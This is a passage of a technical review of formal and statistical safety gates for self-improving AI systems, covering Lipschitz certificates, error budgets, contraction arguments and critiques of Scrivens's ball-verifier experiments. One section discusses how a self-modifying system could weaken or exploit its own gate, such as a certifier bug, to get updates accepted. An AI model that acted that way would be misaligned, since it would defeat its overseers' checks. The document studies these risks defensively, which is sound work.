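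Adding a class invalidates the certificate even if no existing weight changes. Take the earlier network with scores of 2.1 and 0.7, L = 1 and a certified radius of 0.99. If a developer adds a class that scores 1.9 on the same input, the margin falls from 1.4 to 0.2 and the radius to 0.14, although B is zero for all the old scores. If the new class's row of weights has length 1, it can also raise the last layer's spectral norm from 1 to as much as √2, which would reduce the radius to 0.10. The old certificate covers only the classes that existed when it was calculated, so the developer has to recalculate every stored radius with the new class included.

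## Keeping a guarantee through many updates

A self-improving system may make thousands of updates. Nobody can examine each one in advance, but a proof by induction can cover them all. If the initial network has some property and every permitted update preserves it, then every later network has it too. This holds for any number of updates, because exact preservation leaves no error to accumulate. The hard part is proving that every permitted update preserves the property.

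### Three properties

The easiest property to keep through updates is that every layer is 1-Lipschitz. If the network's parameterisation guarantees this, it holds after every update to the free parameters, even one from a faulty training program. An orthogonal optimiser instead relies on induction, because it computes each new matrix from the current one. If the current matrix is not orthogonal, the next one won't be either.

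Suppose a network classifies 10,000 stored test images correctly, each with a margin of at least 0.2. Ordinary training does nothing to preserve these margins, even if every layer stays orthogonal. A gate can enforce them by running each candidate on all the images and rejecting it if any margin falls below 0.2. The induction then works, but only because every candidate is checked. If L = 1, every stored image keeps a certified radius of at least 0.141.

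The check protects an unseen image only if it lies within the certified radius of a test image, and few new photographs are that close to one. For example, if a two-class network has a single 1-Lipschitz score and a test image scores 0.2, an unseen image at distance 1 can have any score between −0.8 and 1.2. An update could flip the unseen image's class without changing the test image's score.

### Slack that multiplies

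Many updates preserve a bound only approximately. Rounding can push singular values above 1, or a gate may allow a small rise in L in exchange for accuracy. If every update raises L by 1 per cent, L is 2.7 times its original value after 100 updates and about 21,000 times after 1,000. If the margins stay the same, every certified radius shrinks by 63 per cent over the first 100 updates.

Suppose instead that update number t may multiply L by at most 1 + 0.01/t². The first update may then add up to 1 per cent, and the tenth up to 0.01 per cent. The product of these factors stays below 1.02, however many updates follow.

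In general, let ε_t ≥ 0 be the slack at step t. Then

1 + Σ ε_t ≤ Π (1 + ε_t) ≤ exp(Σ ε_t).

The left inequality holds because expanding the product gives 1, every ε_t and other non-negative terms. The right one holds because 1 + ε is at most e^ε. The product therefore stays bounded exactly when the ε_t have a finite sum. With slack of 0.01/t, the sum grows like a logarithm, so the product is unbounded, but L would take roughly 10³⁰ updates to double. For a run of known length, only the total slack matters. A thousand updates with slack of 0.002 per cent each also keep the product at about 1.02.

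The same kind of product appears in Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, where they bound how much a single training example can affect the final weights. They compare two training runs whose data differ in one example. A gradient step of size η can stretch the distance between the two sets of weights by a factor of 1 + βη, where β limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights. If the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is at most 1, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most

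(2S/m) · e^(βS),

where S is the sum of the step sizes and m the number of examples. With m = 50,000 and β = 1, this is 0.0001 for S = 1 but 8.8 for S = 10, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that nobody chose the step sizes by looking at the training data.

A gate that compares each candidate only with its predecessor allows this kind of drift. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, cite a precedent in medical software. Jean Feng and colleagues studied rules that approve a new version if it is not much worse than the current one, and found that quality can decline through a series of approvals, which they call bio-creep. For L, the remedy is to calculate the bound from the new weights and compare it with a fixed ceiling, so that earlier updates no longer matter. LipNeXt's correction at the end of each epoch works similarly.

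Losses of margin add across updates instead of multiplying. In the three-layer example, each update could reduce the certified radius, which started at 0.707, by 0.3. Unless someone recomputes the margin, the bound therefore guarantees a positive radius after two updates but not three.

### Failure probabilities that add

A statistical certificate can be wrong, and each new one adds to the total risk. If a gate has at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a bad update each time, the chance of at least one mistake in n updates is at most 5n per cent, so the bound is useless once n reaches 20. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of exactly 5 per cent, at least one would be more likely than not after 14 updates.

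The solution is a fixed error budget. Choose a total failure probability δ and give the k-th test the share

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares add up to δ over an unlimited number of tests. With δ = 0.05, the first test may fail with probability 0.025 and the tenth with probability 0.00045.

Wu and colleagues use such a budget to relax the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Their version requires statistical evidence instead of a proof. Its gate freezes the candidate, reserves α_k from the budget, and then scores the candidate and the current system on the same newly sampled examples.

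One of their tests works like a bet with a starting capital of 1. After each example, the test multiplies the capital by 1 + λX, where X is the difference between the two scores and λ is a fraction chosen beforehand. If the candidate is no better on average, the capital does not grow in expectation, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α_k is at most α_k. The gate can therefore check the capital after every example and accept the candidate as soon as the capital reaches 1/α_k, which is 2,200 on the tenth attempt.

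Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every update accepted in the run really improves the average score, even if candidates depend on all earlier results. But rejected candidates also use up budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

The score can be any measure with values between 0 and 1. If it is 1 when the network classifies an image correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.141, and 0 otherwise, the theorem guarantees that certified robust accuracy on new images from the same distribution never falls, except with probability δ. This partly makes up for the missing guarantee on unseen images, because it protects average accuracy, though not the result for any particular image.

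Confirming a small improvement takes many examples. By a formula in the paper, a 90 per cent chance of accepting a true gain of one percentage point requires about 211,000 examples at a failure probability of 0.05, rising to 368,000 on the tenth attempt and 631,000 on the thousandth. This growth is slow, but a limit on the evidence per attempt has a more serious effect. If no test result is more than C times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change, the k-th attempt succeeds with probability at most C·α_k. The expected number of accepted updates over an unlimited run is then at most C·δ, so improvement eventually stops.

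In simulations of 40 rounds, between 0.15 and 0.20 per cent of the budgeted runs accepted a change that was no improvement. When every test had a failure probability of 5 per cent, between 3.35 and 3.95 per cent of runs did so. But almost all the mistakes that the budget prevented were accepting changes that had no effect. The budgeted runs also rejected more useful changes, so over runs this short they ended with lower scores.

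Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier and proposed two updates to it. On sampled images, the first update corrected 3,941 of the current network's errors and introduced 954 new ones, so the gate accepted it. The second had scored 0.43 points higher during development, but it corrected 401 errors and introduced 405, so the gate rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure runs, but they are too few to test its error rate.

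### SEA, a coding agent with an error budget

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds an error budget into an agent called SEA. The weights of its language model stay frozen, while updates change a small set of preferences among written strategies, as well as the agent's prompts, tools and step limits. For each edit to the prompts or limits, a gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and computes a lower confidence bound on the gain. It then subtracts an allowance for how the edit changes the agent's data, and accepts the edit if the result is no more than a small tolerance below zero. Unless that tolerance is zero, each accepted edit can make the agent slightly worse, and these losses can add up even if every test is correct.

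SEA spends its budget according to

δ_k = δ / (3.39 · k · log²(k + 1)),

which leaves about six times as much for the thousandth test as the earlier formula does. The constant matters. Sengupta notes that replacing 3.39 with 2 would make the shares add up to 1.69 times the budget, so a nominal 5 per cent would really be 8.5.

The experiments provide almost no evidence about the gate. On 52 programming tasks, the full system solved 34 and a control with every algorithm switched off solved 29. But Sengupta had disabled the edit gate in the full system, because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for everything else. In a separate run with only the gate switched on, it accepted no edits, so the agent was effectively the control. That run solved 36 tasks, seven more than the control, which is a larger difference than the full system's five-task gain.

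The theory is also incomplete. Each statistical test is valid under its published assumptions, but Sengupta conjectures, and does not prove, that the combined guarantee still holds when the agent generates its own proposals and data.

### When the update rule is a contraction

Some update rules limit their own total movement. Let G be the map from the weights before a round to the weights after it, and suppose that G is a contraction with factor q < 1. Then

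‖θ_(t+1) − θ_t‖ = ‖G(θ_t) − G(θ_(t−1))‖ ≤ q · ‖θ_t − θ_(t−1)‖,

so every step is at most q times as long as the one before. If the first step has length s, the total movement is at most

s + qs + q²s + … = s / (1 − q).

With s = 0.01 and q = 0.9, the weights never move more than 0.1 from where they started, so one verified region of radius 0.1 covers every later network. Scrivens's ball verifier can keep the same ball throughout if s/(1 − q) ≤ m/L. G only needs to contract inside the region, because by the same calculation the weights never leave it.

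A contraction also tolerates an error in every round. If each round misses G(θ_t) by at most e, the distance from the start is at most (s + e)/(1 − q). In the example, an error of 0.001 in every round raises this bound from 0.1 to only 0.11. The bound also holds if the update rule changes between rounds, as long as it stays within e of G.

The guarantee requires a proven value of q, however. The ratio of two successive step lengths gives only a lower bound on q, as a sampled gradient does for a network's Lipschitz constant. Errors in q matter most when q is close to 1. With q = 0.999, the radius rises to 10.

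If a system revises its output without changing its weights, the Lipschitz constants multiply as they do across identical layers. Revising a draft n times with one fixed map of Lipschitz constant L gives the bound Lⁿ.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known contraction result for repeated retraining. It studies models that influence the data they later learn from. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In each round, the bank collects data under its current model θ, then replaces θ with the model that minimises the average loss on those data.

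The theorem has three conditions. First, changing the weights by a distance d must shift the data distribution by at most κd in earth mover's distance (the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other). Second, the gradient of the loss must change by at most β times any change in a data point or in the weights. Third, the loss must be γ-strongly convex in the weights, meaning it curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ.

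If the weights change by d, the data shift by at most κd, so the gradient of the average loss changes by at most βκd. Strong convexity then limits the movement of the minimum to βκd/γ. Retraining is therefore a contraction with factor

q = κβ/γ

whenever κ < γ/β, and by the Banach theorem it converges to a unique stable model that further retraining leaves unchanged.

In one of the paper's examples, a model has a single weight θ, and retraining replaces it with μ + κθ. If μ = κ = 0.2 and the weight starts at 0, it becomes 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25, which is exactly the first step divided by 1 − q. The stable model is not the best one, because a weight of 0.333 minimises the loss on the data that weight produces.

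*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases with κ between γ/(2β) and γ/β in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss on its own data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2κ/γ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the data, but this distance can be large. Convergence limits where the weights can go, but whether the networks there are safe depends on the verified region.

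Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing. For example, if the loss is linear in θ, and therefore not strongly convex, the weight can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however small κ is. The conditions are not always necessary, and a survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes retraining without them only as lacking a guarantee.

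Neural networks generally do not meet the conditions. Reordering the hidden neurons of a trained network gives different weights with the same loss, whereas a strongly convex loss has a single minimum. Sengupta adds that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of an estimate of κ made during operation, and that the contraction condition may fail for large language models.

Finite data weaken the result further. The theorem then requires κ < γ/(2β) and only guarantees that the weights come within a distance r of the stable model. The number of samples needed per round grows like (1/(κr))^k for k-dimensional data. With κr = 0.1 and ten dimensions, each round needs on the order of ten billion samples.

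A related result covers generative models that learn partly from their own output. Let λ be the amount of generated data relative to real data in each round. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that retraining is stable near the best model the architecture can represent if

λ · (1 + Lε/α) < ½.

Here ε is the distance between the best model's output and the real data, α is the minimum curvature of the training objective at that model, and L is a Lipschitz constant for how that curvature varies with the data. If the best model matches the real data exactly, ε is zero and λ must be below ½, which means fewer than one generated example for every two real ones. If Lε/α = 1, the limit falls to one for every four.

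A model that learns only the average of its data shows why real data help. Retraining on both real and generated data gives (real average + λ · generated average)/(1 + λ), which multiplies any error in the model by λ/(1 + λ). For λ = ½, each round removes two thirds of the error. With generated data alone, the factor is 1, so sampling errors from every round accumulate. The theorem applies only to models that start near the best one, but it allows the same real examples to be reused in every round.

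### When a self-modifying system can still learn

Contraction arguments assume that the weights keep the same shape, but a self-improving system may also enlarge its own model. Wang and colleagues ask when such a system can still learn reliably from examples. Their criterion, which is standard in learning theory, is that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some finite number of examples must be enough, whatever distribution they come from.

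Self-modification preserves learnability if and only if the set of all models the system could reach under its own rule for accepting changes has a finite VC dimension K. If K is finite, enough examples bring the training error close to the true error for all reachable models at once. If K is infinite, then for any sample size m there are 2m inputs that the reachable models can label in every possible way, so correct labels for half of them reveal nothing about the other half.

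One of the paper's examples classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. With degree d, this classifier can label any d + 1 points in every possible way. If a system adds a degree whenever its score improves, K has no limit unless the system sets a maximum degree.

The limit has to apply to the whole collection, not just to each stage separately. A stage with a single function has VC dimension zero, but infinitely many such stages can together contain functions that label any set of points in every way. A ReLU network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, so retraining its weights cannot break the condition.

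Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a gate with two parts. The capacity part requires the new model to belong to a family, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. The validation part requires the error on n held-out examples to fall by at least 2e + τ. Here τ is the improvement the designer wants, and e bounds the difference between validation error and true error for every model in the family:

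e ≈ √((K + log(1/δ))/n).

Each model's validation error can differ from its true error by up to e, so if validation error falls by at least 2e + τ from the old model to the new one, true error falls by at least τ. Requiring this fall limits the number of updates the gate can accept. If the true error starts at 30 per cent, no model in the family can get below 5 per cent, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 25 updates.

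The failure probability δ covers all the updates together, because the bound on validation error holds for the whole family at once. The gate can therefore reuse one validation set without dividing δ among the updates, as long as nobody uses that set to choose the family or the thresholds.

In return, the validation test is very strict. With K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, e is about 0.10 even before including the hidden constant, so an update must reduce the error by more than 20 percentage points to pass. With K = 1,000,000, e is about 10 and no update can pass.

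Counting the possible outcomes gives a better bound if the proposer learns only whether each update passed. A hundred pass-or-fail results can lead to at most 2¹⁰⁰ different candidates, and 10,000 examples are enough to bound the error of all of them to within 6 points. The required fall is then 12 points plus τ, which is still more than most real improvements achieve.

The theorem assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution, a loss between 0 and 1, and a validation set independent of the training set. Data that the system generates or selects can violate these assumptions. The analysis also treats one kind of change at a time, so a system that changes several parts at once needs a limit on everything the combined changes can reach. Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, because the theorem concerns the worst possible distribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that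 large networks often generalise well where the theory gives no guarantee.

### Changes to the constraint, the task or the checker

Induction works only while the property and the rule for permitted updates stay the same. It doesn't cover an update that removes or loosens the constraint, such as fine-tuning a parameterised network's stored matrices directly, replacing a convolution with standard attention, or raising the limit K. After such an update, someone has to prove the property again for the new network and start a new induction from there.

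*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies agents that modify the software around a language model, and it assumes no measure of distance between modifications. Without one, there is no ball to verify and no contraction factor to calculate, although a statistical gate can still compare the old and new versions.

A new task also invalidates the old certificate. Adding a class can reduce a margin without changing any existing score, and a shift in the data can reduce the average that a statistical gate protected. Wu and colleagues warn that dividing time into periods, each with its own error budget, does not solve this. Restoring the gate's guarantee requires a new argument that its samples represent the new data.

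The most serious case is an update that changes the gate itself, because a system that can weaken its gate can then get any update accepted. The system need not intend harm. The coding error in GloRo's certifier gave high certified accuracy to a fragile network, and a system searching for changes with a high certified score could have found and exploited this error. To prevent edits to the gate, Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the budget records in a protected layer that no candidate may alter. Wang and colleagues require the gate either to stay fixed or to accept only changes to itself that preserve the capacity limit. They acknowledge that this leads to a regress, because something must then protect the rule for changing the gate.

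An inductive proof can also cover changes to the checker if each new checker comes with a proof that it accepts only updates the old one would have accepted. A stricter checker can meet this condition, but a growing system is more likely to need one that accepts new kinds of update, which requires a separate proof.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any certification method fixed in advance fails to certify some safe agents, meaning agents that never run a given dangerous program. A certification method provides a way to list the agents it certifies, and no algorithm can list all the safe ones without including an unsafe one. Limiting the size of the programs makes the list of safe agents finite, but no algorithm can produce that list from the size limit. The theorem concerns agents that can run arbitrary programs, so it does not rule out bounding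 the Lipschitz constant of a fixed network. It also does not rule out a gate that rejects every update it cannot certify, although such a gate will reject some safe updates.

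## Tests of a Lipschitz gate on self-modifying systems

The ball verifier is the most direct attempt to use a Lipschitz bound as a gate for a self-improving system. Arsenios Scrivens described it in two single-author preprints in March 2026. One contains the theory, and the other, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), contains most of the experiments. Nobody appears to have published a review or replication of either. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study gates of the same kind in *The Self-Improvement Problem* but do not discuss Scrivens's work.

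### The claimed limit on classifiers

A gate errs when it accepts an unsafe update or rejects a safe one. Let f_n be the probability that it accepts an unsafe proposal at step n, and a_n the probability that it accepts a safe one. For an unlimited run, Scrivens requires Σf_n to be finite, which bounds the expected number of unsafe updates accepted, and Σa_n to be infinite, so that the gate never stops accepting safe updates.

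The theory paper argues that no classifier can do both if safe and unsafe proposals overlap, meaning that unsafe proposals can land in every region where safe ones can. The proof considers the set of proposals that the gate accepts. The probability a_n is the integral, over that set, of how much more common each proposal is among safe updates than among unsafe ones. Hölder's inequality then gives

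a_n ≤ C · f_n^β, with β < 1,

where C and β depend on the two distributions. If f_n = 1/n² and β = 2/3, for example, a_n is at most C/n^(4/3), and these terms have a finite sum.

The limit is severe even for a good classifier. Suppose the gate reads one score that follows a bell curve for both safe and unsafe proposals, with the averages one standard deviation apart. The best threshold that accepts 1 per cent of unsafe proposals accepts 9.2 per cent of safe ones. If it accepts only one in a million unsafe proposals, it accepts about 87 in a million safe ones. A verifier that accepted half of the safe proposals would accept 500,000 of every million.

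However, the limit covers only risk schedules that fall at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. SEA's error budget has a finite sum but falls more slowly, like 1/(n·log²n). With that schedule and the two bell curves, a_n/f_n grows roughly like exp(√(2·log n)), fast enough to make Σa_n infinite. A classifier can therefore meet both requirements, though acceptances become very rare. The theory paper acknowledges that the infinite-run result fails for such schedules and relies instead on a ceiling for finite runs. The introduction to the experiments omits this exception.

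### The ball verifier

The verifier starts from a controller with weights θ₀ that steers a robot safely through a list of scenarios. The gate accepts new weights θ if ‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L, where m is the robot's smallest distance from any obstacle under θ₀ and L bounds how fast its path changes with the weights. Every point of the new path then lies less than m from the corresponding point of the old one. Since the old path stayed at least m from every obstacle, the new path cannot touch one. The proof is correct if m and L are correct, and L only has to hold for pairs of weights that include θ₀, like the anchored constant for inputs. The check takes 0.01 milliseconds, whereas simulating the controller takes 410.

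The guarantee covers only the listed scenarios. According to the theory paper, a classifier's guarantee is just as restricted, because it applies only to the distribution its training data came from, and the verifier is exact within its domain. The comparison is fair, but if someone moves an obstacle, the margin has to be measured again before the gate can accept anything.

### What the gate can see

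The theory paper also considers accepting an update only if several classifiers all agree. It rejects this idea because any accept-or-reject rule has a region of accepted proposals, and the limit applies to that region. By the same reasoning, the limit should apply to the ball verifier, whose acceptance region is a ball.

The ball escapes because it contains safe weights and no unsafe ones, which the overlap assumption rules out. If the safety test is deterministic, every set of weights is either safe or unsafe, so the two groups share no members. The theory paper claims that they still overlap when both come from splitting a single distribution of proposals, but this is wrong in full parameter space.

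Safe and unsafe updates overlap when the gate is given less than the full weights. Suppose an update has two weights, each of which can take any value, and is safe if their sum is below 1. A gate given both weights can accept the safe updates and reject the unsafe ones. A gate given only the first cannot, because any value of the first weight could occur with a safe or an unsafe second weight. Many practical gates have this limitation because they use only a few test scores to evaluate an update. The theorem is therefore informative about gates that are given a lossy summary, but it does not show that verification succeeds where classification must fail. Scrivens lists perfectly separable distributions as an exception to the limit but does not note that the ball verifier depends on that exception.

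The classifier experiments also leave the question open. Scrivens tested 18 configurations on a controller with 240 parameters, and all failed the two requirements. Some used 13 summary features, such as the norms of the weight matrices, and others used all 240 weights. One deep network that used all the weights fitted its 1,000 training examples perfectly, yet its false acceptance rates summed to 52 over the test run. Overlap can't explain that failure, but a thousand examples may be too few to learn a complicated boundary in 240 dimensions.

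Most of these classifiers also used a fixed threshold. A fixed gate with a constant, nonzero rate of false acceptance has an infinite Σf_n, so it fails whether or not the theorem is true. A test of the theorem would tighten the threshold at every step and measure how quickly a_n falls. The closest experiment used a gate retrained every 50 steps, which rejected everything after step 42.

Moser and colleagues prove a different limit, which holds even for a gate that can read a candidate's complete code. If candidates can be arbitrary programs, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. A gate can still avoid false acceptances by requiring a proof of improvement, but it will then miss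 infinitely many real improvements. The ball verifier similarly misses improvements because it rejects everything outside the ball.

### A controller with 240 parameters

In the first test of the ball verifier, a small recurrent network steered a simulated robot around three circular obstacles. Scrivens searched 5,000 random controllers for a safe one and found one with a margin of 0.326 over 100 pairs of start and target positions. He multiplied the largest stretch in 300 trial perturbations by a safety factor of 2.5 to estimate the Lipschitz constant L as 44.57, which gave a ball radius of 0.0073. All 200 controllers drawn at random from the ball were safe. The gate then accepted all 500 proposals, with no false acceptances.

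The ball verifier was tested on far smaller proposals than the classifiers were. The classifiers' proposals were random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight and a typical length of 0.155, about 21 times the radius. Only about 19 per cent of them were safe. The ball verifier's proposals had a standard deviation of 0.00033 per weight and a typical length of 0.005. When Scrivens gave the ball verifier proposals of the larger size, it accepted none. A safety shield that simulated each proposal in full accepted a good number of them without a mistake, but it used about 2,000 times as much computation.

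With the small proposals, a gate that accepted everything would also have scored 500 out of 500. Scrivens says the results do not apply where the safety margin is so large that no gate is needed, and this run seems to be such a case.

The number of accepted proposals is also a poor measure of improvement. After 500 independent changes of length 0.005, the weights would be about 0.114 from where they started, or 16 times the radius. The 500 accepted proposals must therefore have been variations on nearly the same controller, not independent steps that built on one another. A gate that accepted such variations forever would satisfy the requirement that Σa_n is infinite, even if the system never improved.

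If performance changes by at most G per unit of distance in the weights, it can improve by at most G·m/L in total within a single ball of radius m/L, however many steps the gate accepts. Scrivens also tried following the performance gradient inside one ball. The gate accepted all 200 steps, and performance rose by 2.95 per cent. By then the weights were 95 per cent of the way from the centre of the ball to its edge, the farthest the program allowed.

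### Sampled constants and analytical ones

Scrivens repeated the construction for controllers with 84 to 17,408 parameters and estimated L in two ways. The sampled value comes from trying perturbations and includes the safety factor. The analytical value comes from equations for how the path responds to each weight.

| Parameters | Sampled L | Analytical L | Radius from sampled L | Radius from analytical L |
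|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 0.063 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 11.16 | 141 | 0.026 | 0.0021 |
| 2,688 | 9.12 | 1,849 | 0.035 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 0.024 | 0.00003 |

For the largest controller, the two values differ by a factor of almost 770. A sampled L is not a valid bound, and the problem gets worse as the number of parameters grows. For example, if the path responded to only one direction in the space of 17,408 weights, the best of 200 random directions would typically reveal about 2 per cent of the true slope. The safety factor of 2.5 would raise the estimate to about 6 per cent.

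Testing random controllers from the ball has the same weakness, because such controllers hardly move in the one direction that matters. In this example, 200 random controllers would typically all be safe even if L were 40 times too small. Scrivens found every sampled controller safe with each safety factor from 1 to 4. Since a factor of 1 adds no protection, this result shows how little such a test can detect. Using an optimiser to search the ball for an unsafe controller would be a much stronger test. Scrivens lists the lack of adversarial tests as a limitation.

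Scrivens describes the guarantee from the analytical value of L as unconditional, but the published argument does not prove it. The proof needs a bound on the slope across the whole ball, and the equations give only the slope at θ₀, because they follow the response along the path of the original controller. For example, the function θ² has slope 0.02 at θ = 0.01. With a margin of 0.1, using that slope as L gives a radius of 5, but at θ = 5.01 the function has risen by about 25, far more than 0.1. The analytical balls may well be safe, because L is much larger than any value found by sampling.

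A cruder formula gives L = 3,227 for a 240-parameter controller. It is based on Grönwall's inequality, which bounds how fast small differences can grow over time. As printed, the formula bounds the change in the controller's output instead of the robot's path, and it uses the norms of the original weights. A valid version would have to account for the robot's motion and the larger weight norms possible within the ball.

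The small radii also restrict what the system can learn. A radius of 0.00003 spread evenly over 17,408 weights allows each weight to change by about 0.0000002. In bfloat16, a weight near 0.1 cannot change by less than about 0.0005, so rounding would erase the update. Scrivens reports that the permitted change per weight shrinks like d^(−0.54), where d is the number of parameters, but the published values match the sampled radii. The analytical radii give a much steeper fall, roughly d^(−1.56) between the smallest and largest controllers.

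Updates can be larger if they change only some of the parameters. In one 240-parameter controller, changing only the time constants, which set how quickly each neuron responds, allowed a radius 37 times larger than changing all the parameters. This figure also depends on sampled Lipschitz constants.

### Moving the ball

Ball chaining lets the controller move beyond a single ball. The program measures the margin m_k of the current controller, estimates its Lipschitz constant L_k, and sets the radius r_k to m_k/(2.5·L_k). It proposes steps along the performance gradient and accepts those that stay inside the ball. After the planned number of steps, it verifies the best accepted controller on all the scenarios and uses it as the next centre. The norm check takes very little compute, but the whole loop takes much more because the program estimates each gradient by evaluating slightly altered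 controllers.

The table shows one run of ten balls for each of three systems, with values from the first and last balls. The Reacher is a simulated two-joint arm whose controller has 496 parameters.

| System | Performance | Margin | Radius | Final distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with 240 parameters | 0.197 to 0.213 | 0.357 to 0.050 | 0.050 to 0.007 | 0.120 |
| Reacher | −11.9 to −8.7 | 2.88 to 5.61 | 0.074 to 0.780 | 1.430 |
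| Reacher with obstacles | −11.8 to −9.8 | 0.046 to 0.001 | 0.084 to 0.005 | 0.319 |

The margin and the radius both grew for the Reacher without obstacles, which makes it look like the best case. In this experiment, a controller counts as safe if its average reward is at least −20, and the optimiser maximises the same reward. Improvement could hardly have made the system less safe under that definition, so the result is weak support for Scrivens's comment that "improvement makes the system safer". The other two simulated bodies in the study, a swimmer and a running cheetah, also have safety thresholds based on reward.

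Adding two circular obstacles separated safety from reward. The optimiser then moved the arm towards the obstacles until almost no margin was left. Reward stopped improving at −9.8 after the sixth ball, and the last four balls moved the weights only from 0.305 to 0.319. Scrivens expects margins to shrink this way whenever better performance lies near the safety boundary.

Chaining can move the weights a total distance of at most r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …, so they can move without limit only if this sum is infinite. In the obstacle run, the radii shrank by a little under half per ball towards the end. If that continued, all the later balls together would let the weights move only about 0.006 further. Even an infinite sum would not guarantee progress, because the weights could go round in circles. The claim that chaining allows unbounded improvement therefore needs evidence that margins stay large,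 and the obstacle run suggests that they do not.

Scrivens repeated the same experiment with five random seeds and reports 6 false acceptances in 400 checks for one seed and none for the other four. Those counts average 1.2 per seed, but the reported average is 1.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The reported figures would fit 6 false acceptances in one seed and 1 in another. Either way, at least one of the estimates of m and L was wrong, because the proof rules out false acceptances when both are right.

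The theory paper addresses the objection that a verifier with an estimated L is no more certain than a classifier. It argues that a classifier's errors are mathematically unavoidable, while the validity of L is a falsifiable engineering claim that better estimation can strengthen. This is a reasonable argument for a gate with a proven L, but for the Reacher with obstacles, the experiment falsified the combination of estimates that the gate relied on.

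Verifying every new centre leaves another gap, because the test covers only a limited set of situations. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. For example, a program might be able to solve ten tasks but exceed the test's time limit on all of them, so its test score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program solve one task within the limit but lose the ability to solve another. After five updates, the test score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. This can happen without any attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss. The Reacher test has a similar limit of 500 steps per episode, so it would miss a collision at step 501.

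### Bounds for LoRA updates

Fine-tuning a large language model often uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each chosen weight matrix and adds the product of two much thinner trainable matrices. Layer normalisation limits the size of the vectors that enter attention, so a finite bound on the effect of a LoRA change exists even though standard attention has none on unbounded inputs. The theory paper bounds the change in the output by

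Σ_k ℓ_k · ‖Δθ_k‖ · Π_(j>k) P_j.

Here ℓ_k bounds how fast layer k's output changes with its LoRA weights, and P_j is the Lipschitz constant of the later layer j. This has the same form as the layer-by-layer bound B for a single update.

The gate in the theory paper only checks that Σ ℓ_k·‖Δθ_k‖ is at most m. It omits the product of the later layers' Lipschitz constants, which can be enormous. According to the appendix, one can calculate this product in advance and include it in the constants. That would be valid if the calculation also allowed for updates to the later layers, but the published radii do not seem to include the product. For a 28-layer model the size of Qwen-7B, with ℓ_k = 94, the radius per layer is 0.00011, which is a margin of 0.3 divided by 28 × 94. The same calculation reproduces the radii of the three smaller models. If each later layer only doubled a change, the first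 layer's term would need another factor of 2²⁷, or about 134 million. The claim that two gradient steps fit inside the safe ball at this scale depends on leaving out the product.

The formula for ℓ_k also drops factors that appear in the preceding inequality. One of them is the squared length of the normalised input, which is 768 for each token in GPT-2 if the learned scales are all 1.

The theory paper's test on GPT-2 instead estimated the Lipschitz constant L from samples. A model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was less than twice the value after fine-tuning. The margin was 16.31 and L was 0.168, including a safety factor of 5. Dividing the margin by L gives a radius of 97, but the experiment capped it at 2.53, half the length of the vector of LoRA weights. All 50 random models inside the cap were safe, while 8 of 100 outside it were unsafe.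 If any of those 8 lay within 97 of the centre, L was too small and only the cap kept the gate from accepting them.

### Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model

The largest experiment applied ball chaining to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Scrivens trained 1.26 million LoRA weights for 200 steps. The safety test had ten adversarial prompts, and the margin was the share the model handled safely, which was 1.0 at the start. The layers' sampled constants added up to 90.59, so the radius was 1/90.59 = 0.0110.

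The gate accepted 158 steps without running the prompts. The other 42 steps each triggered the safety test, passed it and became new centres. The training loss fell from 9.64 to 1.75. Scrivens detected no safety violations, but ran the prompts at only 42 of the 200 steps. The time saved is also unclear, because the reported 21 minutes for the 42 tests exceeds the total run time of 754 seconds (less than 13 minutes).

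Scrivens reports that the weights moved 2.583 in total, or 234 times the radius, but 42 moves of at most 0.0110 each add up to at most 0.46. Most of the movement may have come from steps that left the ball and relied on the prompt test alone. Or the program may have allowed each of the 28 layers to move by 0.0110, which would let the whole set of LoRA weights move by 0.058. The total movement would then be about 44 times the effective radius.

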